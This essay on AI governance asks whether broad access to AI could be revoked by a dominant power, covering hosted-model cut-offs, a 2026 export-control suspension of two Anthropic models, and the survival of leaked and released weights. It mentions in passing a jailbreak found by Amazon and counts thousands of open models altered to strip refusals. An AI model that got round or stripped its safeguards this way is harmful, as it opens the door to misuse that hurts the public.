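# Whether broad access to AI can be taken back

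## What access to AI consists of and what taking it back would mean

In AI governance, the reversibility of AI diffusion is the question of whether an actor that came to dominate the rest could take capable AI away from everyone else. Diffusion means the spread of AI models, and of the means to run them, to many independent holders. A billion or more people already use AI, mostly through apps and websites, and some of them keep copies of models that no company can recall. A Consolidator is a state, coalition or company that has gained dominance and tries to take AI access away from others. How much access a Consolidator could take away depends on what that access consists of, which depends on how the technology works.

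### Models, weights and chips

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Nearly all current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths, and they are stored in a file. An algorithm sets them during training by running the network on an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights slightly after each error to reduce it. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

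Running the finished model is called inference. Each request requires a huge number of multiplications with the model's weights, so the machine must hold the weights in fast memory and do arithmetic quickly. Inference therefore needs chips too, though far fewer than training does. The computing power needed for either job, mostly specialised chips, is usually called compute.

Someone who gets hold of the file gets the result of the training without paying for it, but still pays for inference with every use. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how much more it can take to run a model than to have the file. According to Gupta, a technology blogger, it has 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights), and Moonshot published all of them on July 27, 2026. For each token, or fragment of a word, the model uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", which are sub-networks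 within it. That saves arithmetic but little memory, because the next token may use different experts. Even heavily compressed, at half a byte per weight, the file is about 1.4 trillion bytes. An ordinary hard drive can store that, but a home computer's fast memory is far too small to hold it.

### Three ways of having access

Most people use hosted models. The model runs on a provider's computers, and the user reaches it over a network and never touches the weights. This leaves the provider with a great deal of control: *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring, rate limits, revoking a user's access and discontinuing the model altogether. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and required a licence for use by any foreign national, inside the United States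 or out. Anthropic then disabled Fable 5 for all users worldwide, as the newsletter essay *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* recounts. The restriction was temporary. It still helped to prompt a British government review of what losing the leading American models would cost the country, according to a Financial Times story summarised by Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

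Other users run open-weight models on rented machines. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights for anyone to download, so a user can rent chips from a cloud company and load the weights, or pay a firm that has already loaded them. According to Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up*, dozens of companies offer the second arrangement, generally at less than a tenth of the per-token price of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. The developer can no longer cut these users off, but the owner of the chips can, and so can anyone with power over that owner. If a cloud company refuses service, the user can take the same weights to a competitor, as long as one exists.

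The remaining group runs downloaded models on their own machines. These users have no provider, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, says a consumer machine running a model has "no network supervisor". They still depend on other people, and *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes their reliance on the online registries where they find models, on common file formats, and on the software that loads and runs the weights. A few organisations control much of this. The dependence probably matters most for newcomers, since someone who already has the model file and working software can keep using them without the registry.

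Effective access means being able to run a model at useful speed and scale, which takes much more than storing its file.

### The claim under test

Many people favour open weights partly because they fear concentrated power. Their full claim is that broad access to AI stops any one actor from making its dominance permanent, provided that nobody can take that access back.

The first half of it has broad support. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list "diffusion of power" among the benefits of open release, because it spreads the capacity to develop and govern AI beyond a small set of powerful countries and laboratories. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose more than two hundred signatories include Google, Meta and OpenAI, makes the commercial case that competition keeps the gains of AI out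 of "a few hands". Researchers who worry about misuse grant the point too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that opening some models might enable acute misuse, and that keeping others closed might concentrate a great deal of power. In a dispute that Kahn reports, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize".

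The proviso gets much less attention. The open letter is about ordinary market competition, where a dominant firm may charge too much but does not send soldiers into its rivals' data centres, as a Consolidator might. If diffusion protects people only while the strongest actor chooses to leave it alone, it fails in the case that worried its advocates.

### Three strengths of reversal

"Undoing" diffusion can mean three rather different things.

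- **Erasure: every copy is gone.** Suppose a company keeps the only copies of a hosted model on its own servers, and a Consolidator takes over the company and wipes them. Nobody can ever run that model again. To do the same to an open-weight model, the Consolidator would have to reach every downloaded copy, including the one on a drive in somebody's desk.
- **Denial of use: copies exist, but few can use them.** An engineer has the weights of Kimi K3 at home. The Consolidator holds the large data centres, and the engineer owns nothing that can run the model at a useful speed. The June restriction on Fable 5 was a brief denial of use as well: Anthropic still had the model and its customers did not.
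- **Loss of leverage: people use the models, but this no longer gives them power against the leader.** GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022, is a fair illustration. Systems of that standard are now very cheap to run, and it is hard to think of much that they would let anyone do against an opponent equipped with the frontier models of late 2026. A Consolidator might not bother to take them away.

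Erasure is the hardest outcome for a Consolidator to achieve, and loss of leverage is the easiest. Loss of leverage is already enough to defeat the claim under test, so the claim's defenders have to show that the model files would survive, that people could still run them, and that running them would affect the balance of power.

The word "few" in the definition of denial also leaves out how powerful the remaining holders of access are. A Consolidator could shut out nearly the whole public and still leave one rival government with its own data centres and a full set of open models. That would be an almost complete reversal by headcount, even though the Consolidator's most important opponent had lost nothing.

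### Stock and flow

A Consolidator can reduce the stock of models and chips people already have by confiscating machines, or cut the flow of new ones by forbidding new open releases or halting chip shipments. The flow looks easier to target because it comes from a limited number of developers and factories, but cutting it leaves the existing stock in place.

The stock of models also lasts longer than the stock of chips. Tse and colleagues describe open release as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model at any time but nobody can withdraw it afterwards. So the stock of published models tends to grow. Model files do not wear out with use, and their holders can move them to new drives. Chips eventually fail, and their owners have to replace them. If the supply of new models and new chips stopped, people would keep their models but gradually lose the machines that run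 them.

They would also fall behind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the lag before open-weight models match the frontier's earlier capabilities at only several months, but that figure applies while developers keep publishing. Once they stop, the best open model gets older while the leader can keep improving its own. This could happen without a Consolidator, because developers can decide to publish less, which is the trend that the title of Alderson's essay refers to.

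### Two rival arguments

The case for permanence starts from the file:

1. Weights are a file, and copying a file costs almost nothing.
2. After publication, many independent holders keep copies, and no complete register of them exists.
3. Nobody can find all of these copies.
4. Wherever a copy survives, access to the model survives.
5. Therefore diffusion is permanent.

The case for reversibility starts from the machine:

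1. Weights do nothing until chips run them.
2. Chips are physical objects, which a sufficiently powerful actor can locate, seize or withhold.
3. A small number of owners and suppliers control the chips that can run capable models.
4. Whoever controls those chips decides who can use the models.
5. Therefore diffusion can be undone.

The two conclusions could both be true, because "permanent" in the first means safe from erasure and "undone" in the second means denial of use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of both. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, he wrote that once developers release weights "they cannot be withdrawn", and also that users need compute to run open models. The measure he put first was control over the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. His aim was to hold back rival governments, not to take AI away from the public,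 but the same reasoning about chips applies to both.

Premises 1 and 2 of the argument for permanence are largely undisputed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", because anyone can keep copying and redistributing the weights indefinitely. Microsoft and its co-signatories, who want more open releases, concede that developers lose control of the weights. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out, people who download a model also retrain it for new purposes or compress it to run more cheaply. A search for files identical to the original would miss every altered version. Premise 3 depends on searches remaining limited, and much better surveillance could make it false.

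Premise 4 is the most open to dispute because it treats holding a model file as effective access, which even sympathetic writers doubt for the largest models. Tse and colleagues, whose two organisations include the Chinese developer Z.AI, say that serving a frontier open-weight model takes substantial compute and expertise. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites empirical studies of model-sharing platforms, which found that compute, data and skill create hierarchies even where the weights are free to all. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that without public compute, the ability to audit open models falls back to whoever owns the chips. In a post on X archived by the newsletter The Code, Amodei argued that open weights help somewhat but "shift the concentration" of power towards those with the most compute, roughly the frontier laboratories and perhaps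 the hardware companies.

Parts of the argument for reversibility are secure too. Premise 1 describes how the technology works. For premise 2, *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) cites Sastry and colleagues (2024), who observe that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. This means an outsider can notice it, an owner can keep others from using it, and an inspector can count it. The same list includes a concentrated supply chain, which falls under premise 3.

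Premise 3 is the part of this argument most open to challenge, because its truth depends on which models count as "capable". It has looked sound for frontier models. According to *Beyond Training*, inference with the largest models has historically needed tightly connected clusters of chips, which give off a detectable signature. In 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, compared one company's plan to own 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of that year with the only hundreds at leading universities. It judged that open weights were unlikely to change the advanced-model industry much.

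Countries without specialised chips can still run models below the frontier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) stresses that they can download smaller versions of open models and use conventional servers. Such servers are common, and *Beyond Training* observes that many small installations may together rival one large one while each is too small to attract notice.

Costs have moved the same way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a Stanford AI Index finding that inference at the level of GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. In the same source, hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, which would only halve them over two years. Most of the remaining factor of 140 presumably came from smaller models that perform as well as larger ones, better software and more competitive pricing. Smaller models and better software help people who already own modest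 machines, which weakens premise 3. But smaller models of equal ability are new models, so a Consolidator who stopped new releases would also cut off much of the improvement.

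## Cutting off hosted models and cloud services

The argument for reversibility is strongest for hosted models, because their users have only an account. Access is revocable if the provider, or anyone who can command the provider, can end it at once, and an account meets this definition. A Consolidator would only have to get a fairly small number of companies to stop answering requests, without searching homes or seizing machines.

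### Who can end a user's access

The model company has the most direct control over access. It can cut off people who use a chat window, as well as the many businesses whose own software sends requests to the model through a connection called an API. Those businesses may not know how many of their tools rely on the API. After the June 2026 suspension, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised clients to check their sales platforms, customer workflows and code-management tools for hidden connections to the withdrawn models.

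A cloud company usually owns the machines that a developer's model runs on. If it stops serving the developer, everyone who used the model through those machines loses access at once. Moving the machines to another country does not solve this, because an American company can still switch off its software there. The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, concluded in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that hosting on French soil might help France bargain with Washington but would not stop a "kill switch" on American services.

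Blocking payments is a cruder way to cut off access. A bank or card company can also end a paid subscription by refusing to process the payments.

Identity checks let a provider choose whom to exclude. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from October 2026 that Anthropic closed accounts immediately after their owners uploaded Russian passports to Persona, a verification service. One of these users was a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available. Anthropic's published policy lists supported countries and does not mention citizenship. The rule behind the closures is unclear, because Anthropic did not comment and some users with Chinese passports passed the same check. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* gives "account creation from an unsupported location" as one reason for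 a ban after verification, which may explain some of the cases.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Within four days the company had switched off both. The early part of this timeline (in US Eastern time) comes mostly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and the later part from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

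- Thursday, June 11, evening: Amazon tells administration officials that its researchers have found a way past the safeguards.
- Friday, June 12, 1 p.m.: the government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic does not do so.
- 5:21 p.m.: Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring access by foreign nationals.
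- About 10 p.m.: users lose Fable 5.
- June 26: Lutnick allows selected American organisations to have Mythos 5 back.
- June 30: the Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models.
- July 1: Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow.

Customers had no notice, and Anthropic had less than five hours between the formal order and the shutdown. The ban on foreign nationals applied even to those who worked for Anthropic. Americans also lost access to the models, although the order did not cover them, because Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

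The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. The requirement was to last "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global (2026) reported.

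It is doubtful that the law allowed this. Export controls traditionally cover handing over a technology, such as source code, whereas the user of a hosted model sends a question and gets an answer. The bureau itself had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One possible reply is that users can train a rival model on enough of the answers, so access amounts to releasing the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, considers this argument and finds it weak. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the general framework at least plausible on its face, but he too doubted that remote use counts as an export.

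A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the department lifted the controls a week later. The legal doubts did not slow the shutdown. Anthropic complied with the controls before disputing them, as most companies would when facing criminal penalties.

### The dispute and the terms of return

The government said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes this to Lutnick's letter. The immediate trigger was Amazon's "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

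Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration the company reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, one of them open-weight, could find the same flaws. It argued that applying the directive's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

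Anthropic seems, on the public evidence, to have had the stronger technical argument, though it was judging its own product and the government never published its case. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the official response was "way out of line" with the contents. Others suspected a grudge, since President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February, after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). These objections did not delay the shutdown.

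Access came back with conditions. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance national-security capabilities, and quick warning of serious jailbreaks. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). When Mythos 5 partially returned earlier, he had said he could change the list of approved organisations "at any time", as quoted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

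Anthropic's other models remained available throughout, including Claude Opus 4.8, its best generally available model until June 9, and so did its competitors' models. A business that had built on Fable 5 could switch to another model, with some loss of quality and perhaps some legal checking. For most customers, the suspension undid about three days of progress.

### Bans by ownership and cut-offs under sanctions

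Model companies also exclude people without a specific order to do so. In September 2025 Anthropic widened its regional restrictions to cover companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) reports that Ant Group and ByteDance kept using Claude despite the restrictions, through overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and that Anthropic responded by stepping up detection.

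Nobody could evade the June shutdown this way, because the service was no longer running for anyone. A government that wants to exclude only some people must either tolerate evasion or also cut off its own citizens and companies, who will complain loudly. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality in June, Americans would have kept Fable 5 and the domestic pressure to restore it would probably have been much weaker. Identity checks like those Meduza describes could therefore make a future cut-off easier to sustain, whatever the company's reasons for introducing them.

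Sanctions can cut off ordinary software in a similar way. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49.13%. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025), Microsoft then suspended its services, and staff lost access to their official email and company data. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court and used an Indian company, Rediff, for email in the meantime. According to Rediff (2025), Microsoft cut the services on a Monday and restored them at 10 a.m. that Wednesday, before the court took up the case.

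The Nayara case is a more worrying precedent than the June order in one respect. Microsoft is American, the sanctions were European and the customer was Indian, so a government can cut off a user abroad through a foreign provider, as long as that provider wants to do business in its territory. Microsoft's business interests presumably helped Nayara too, because the company also operates in India and had reason to avoid a fight in an Indian court. India could push back because it is a sizeable market with independent courts, but a small country facing a Consolidator would have much less to bargain with.

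Providers can also cut off a whole country or one person. The French AI and Digital Council notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after a US executive order. It also cites the case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who has been under US sanctions since 2025 and no longer has access to American digital services.

### What a Consolidator could do differently

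The government quickly reversed its June order. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, attributes the reversal partly to the comparable capabilities that remained available elsewhere. Those alternatives surely weakened the case for the order, but the government lifted the controls only after getting a new safeguard and a set of promises.

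The government also had other reasons to settle. Rozenshtein pointed out that a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the restrictions to end. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions about his standards and procedure. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. These pressures work on a government that needs investors, allies and votes, but a Consolidator that no longer needed them could leave the models off.

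IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* makes a reasonable case that this was a contested safety intervention using the wrong legal tool, not a cutoff aimed at Europe. The models were as unavailable in the United States as in France. But motive matters less than the arguments at the time suggested, because a government with worse intentions could send the same letter.

However, every provider in these cases obeyed. Anthropic ignored a phone call but complied with a letter that threatened penalties, which suggests that it complied because the threat was enforceable. A provider that the Consolidator couldn't penalize could ignore the letter too. If the Consolidator were a company, it could cut off its own customers at will, but not other providers' customers unless it also controlled a government or the chips its competitors rent.

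Cutting off several providers together would remove the substitutes that made the June cut-off tolerable. Something similar happened on a small scale on June 26, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners while Fable 5 was still offline, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request. For a few days, two leading American developers were both keeping their newest models from the public. This was much milder than a full cut-off, since OpenAI was delaying a launch and its existing models stayed available. But Kessler later told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", and sending letters to five companies would take hardly longer than sending a letter to one.

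Hosted open-weight models would take more work to cut off, because so many competing firms serve them. But a government could still find and pressure those firms, since they have addresses, customers and rented machines, and many of them rent from the same few clouds. Having many providers protects users well against a bad decision by one of them, but much less against a government with power over them all.

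The real obstacle is providers in rival states. ChatGPT and Claude are officially unavailable in China, and according to RTÉ the absence of American products spurred the growth of Chinese ones from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. An order from Washington does not bind those companies. As long as China stays independent and its providers are willing to serve foreigners, the United States cannot end hosted access worldwide just by giving orders to its own firms. It would also have to block connections to Chinese providers or go after China's chips. But Chinese providers might not have enough spare chips to take on hundreds of millions of new users at short notice, and Beijing could order them to stop as easily as Washington ordered Anthropic to.

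The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. If one subdued the other, or if they agreed on a joint policy, everyone else would be left with the remaining 10%. Models from France's Mistral, the EU's most credible developer, trail the American ones.

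Nine days before the June order, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. One of its goals, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, is that no supplier should hold a kill switch over sensitive public workloads. Under the draft, though, only around 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong sovereignty standard, and Nolan reports that the Commission has not decided how to finance the wider package. Even if Europe builds all the planned capacity, European companies and governments will be able to cut off access for people who use the new data centres.

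## Copies of released and leaked models

Once people have downloaded a model, no company can cut them off by closing an account. Today's governments would very probably fail to recall the copies too. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues for tougher American action against Chinese AI developers, yet it accepts that a ban cannot reach the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have. A Consolidator would have more power and time, and its chances of recalling the copies would depend on how many there are and how their holders keep them.

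### Why published weights resist recall

Copying a model is easy. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in 2023 as an 87-gigabyte download, which takes about two hours on a 100-megabit-per-second home connection. The compressed version of Kimi K3 is 1,400 gigabytes and would take about 31 hours at that speed.

Copies of a released or leaked model are exact, so a copy of a copy works as well as the developer's own file, and anyone who has one can distribute the model in the developer's place. Holders can check that their copies match by comparing hashes, which are short strings of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single byte produces a different hash, so two people with matching hashes almost certainly have the same file.

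Most people download models from websites, and a government can order a website's owner to remove them. BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users, has no such owner. A BitTorrent link contains a hash that identifies the files. The user's software looks for other people who have them, fetches pieces from several of them at once, checks each piece, and passes pieces on to others. NTIA describes the system as designed to evade control by any one party. But the link stops working if nobody online has a complete set of pieces, even if copies remain on people's drives.

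People also alter the models they download. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for versions altered to no longer refuse harmful requests. It found 3,471 from January 2024 to March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies of them. In late 2025 a new tool let people remove refusals with one command, and the number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss alone has hundreds of such versions, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Some people alter models that others have already altered, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 7% of downloads went to models that had been through at least two rounds of changes.

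A search by hash would miss all these altered versions, but *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses "fingerprints" that could link an altered model to the one it came from. If fingerprints became reliable, a platform could use them to find altered copies on its own servers, but they would not help find copies on drives that nobody has inspected.

### Leaks and withdrawals since 2023

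The best-known leak is of LLaMA, Meta's family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. On February 24, 2023, Meta offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. A week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and users soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts.

Meta responded with copyright claims. In a notice sent to GitHub on March 20, Meta (2023) named one repository, llama-dl, and alleged that most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed. GitHub therefore applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. The notice covered pages that helped people download the model as well as pages that hosted it, so this figure doesn't show how many had the weights. The notice also did nothing about the torrent. In June, two US senators complained to Meta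 that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023).

Mistral deliberately used the same channel on December 8, 2023, when it posted a bare torrent link to Mixtral on Twitter. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Mixtral of experts*, called this a neat marketing trick. Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) followed three days later with an explanation and a permissive licence, Apache 2.0. Mistral released a 281-gigabyte model the same way in April 2024, and by then Willison (2024), in *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*, was calling this the company's standard procedure. Users could lawfully share Mixtral, and it spread, but so did LLaMA, which Meta had forbidden them to share.

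Microsoft has twice tried to take back a model it had published:

- **WizardLM 2, April 2024.** Microsoft's researchers released this language model and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. Several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports.
- **VibeVoice, August and September 2025.** This model turns text into long stretches of realistic speech. Microsoft published it on August 25. On September 4 it deleted the larger version's weights and the code, and a volunteer posted backups of both the same day (PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025)). The next day Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) explained that people had used the tool in ways it had not intended. Another user has since put a copy on Hugging Face, with thanks to the person whose copy they duplicated.

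Other removals seem to have worked better. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three most prolific repackagers of altered models disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 repackagings, about 11% of the total. The makers of *Vision 8B MiniCPM 2 5 Uncensored and Detailed*, an altered image-reading model, withdrew it from Hugging Face after a quarrel with the platform. They ask people who already have the model not to upload it there again, and they tell anyone else who wants it to ask those people, so a newcomer would have to know whom to ask.

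A "leak" does not always involve a model's weights. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), users got into the model in April 2026, reportedly by guessing where it was located. If they had only access, Anthropic could lock them out again. Meta could not do this with LLaMA because its weights had leaked.

These cases show that copies survive weak attempts at removal. Meta sent copyright notices, and Microsoft mostly deleted its own pages. A government that outlawed possession could go further by searching homes and threatening people with prison for keeping a file. The known cases are also biased towards models that survived, because a model that disappeared completely would leave journalists little to write about.

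### Survival, findability and authenticity

To use a copy of a model, a stranger must be able to find it and have some reason to trust it. People often overlook this and treat a model as available as soon as a copy exists somewhere.

Models deleted from one website can survive on another but be hard to find, as happened with Civitai, a website for sharing image-generating models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Volunteers had started saving the models before the deadline. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so that searching for the person's name would not find them. To find a model, users had to enter its old name, old address or hash on a separate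 website.

If that index went offline, the files would still exist, but hardly anyone could find them. An index also helps enforcers as much as users. The 404 Media reporter found the copies by entering researchers' data on the deleted models into the index, and a moderator ordered to remove them could have done the same.

Many more than 10% of the deleted models may have survived, because users may still keep them locally or share them through private channels, as *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) has a larger sample. It found 23,947 image models that broke the rules of at least one major platform, and 40.76% of them had mirrors on other platforms. On one archive site, 997 of 8,318 models were already no longer on the platform they came from. This sample also includes only models that could be found, so it doesn't give a survival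 rate.

People's ability to find a model can also depend heavily on one website. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined links to image models on a 4chan board and found that 98.7% of those to sexually explicit models led to a single archive. Of the models shared there, 63.0% had disappeared from their original platform at least once and were still downloadable. The archive lets people get around the platforms' moderation, but closing it would break nearly all of the board's links to explicit models at once.

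Even without enforcement, most files are hard to find. In a comment that NTIA quotes, GitHub observed that the "default state is obscurity" for anything people post online. Interest also fades. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) describes models that become obsolete and communities that move on to newer ones.

Authenticity matters more when somebody powerful wants people to stop using a model. Mistral posted the Mixtral link from its own account, but a stranger posted the LLaMA link, so the first LLaMA users had to take the contents partly on trust. A Consolidator could exploit this by posting damaged or sabotaged files under the names of well-known models, which would take far less effort than searching for the real ones. A hash from before the takeover would expose the fakes, if people had kept it somewhere safe. Altered versions often have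 no developer's hash to check against, so users have to trust whoever made them.

### The chance that no copy survives

Suppose a Consolidator finds and destroys each of a model's N copies with probability p. If the searches are independent, the chance that no copy survives is p^N.

| Chance of finding each copy | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
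| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The chance of total erasure depends almost entirely on the expected number of missed copies, N × (1 − p). With one expected miss, the chance is 37%; with ten, it is almost zero. To have an even chance of erasing a million copies, the Consolidator would have to miss no more than about one in 1.4 million, and no police force finds anything that reliably.

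The formula describes a single sweep. If one copy survives and its holder shares it again, the Consolidator has to start over.

N is hard to estimate. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million of these and Meta's Llama family had 476 million. The number of copies could be lower than the number of downloads, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly and many users delete what they download. It could also be higher, because a company may download a model once and copy it to thousands of machines. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the models with the most surviving copies are probably small. Far fewer people are likely to keep a model the size of Kimi K3.

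The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, and in September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder. Still, one company will be able to delete a very large number of copies, and a government with power over that company can order it to.

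Suppose all 1,000 copies sit on five platforms, and each platform has a 99% chance of obeying an order to delete everything. The chance that no copy survives is then 0.99 to the power 5, or 95%, compared with 0.004% when the copies were independent. Adding ten copies on private drives, each with a 99% chance of discovery, lowers the 95% to 86%. Adding a hundred instead lowers it to 35%, so the hundred private copies protect the model far better than the thousand uploads do.

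Even deliberate backups may depend on the platform they are meant to protect against. One volunteer keeps an account called *backups* on Hugging Face, with copies of models such as the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-0528. The volunteer asks Hugging Face not to delete the account, explaining that the copies should take up no extra space in its storage system. Presumably the system stores identical data only once, in which case the backup and the original rely on the same stored data.

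Private copies can share a weakness too. If there is a 5% chance that the Consolidator develops a method that finds every copy, such as a scanner inside all common operating systems, the chance of total erasure is at least 5%, however many copies there are. That is more than a thousand times the 0.004% in the table.

Whether any copy survives depends mostly on the most careful holders, because some copies are much harder to find than others. For a given average chance of discovery, this unevenness makes total erasure less likely. If the Consolidator is certain to find 990 copies but has only an even chance of finding each of the other ten, the average chance is 99.5%. Using that average for every copy, the formula gives a 0.7% chance of total erasure, but the true chance is 0.1%.

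A rival state can also shelter copies, just as it can shelter hosted services. Lambert and Brand note that people get open models from platforms besides Hugging Face, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope, and an American order to Hugging Face would not affect those copies.

### The drive in a drawer

Suppose one person secretly keeps a copy of a capable open model on a drive in a drawer, and the Consolidator then deletes every other copy.

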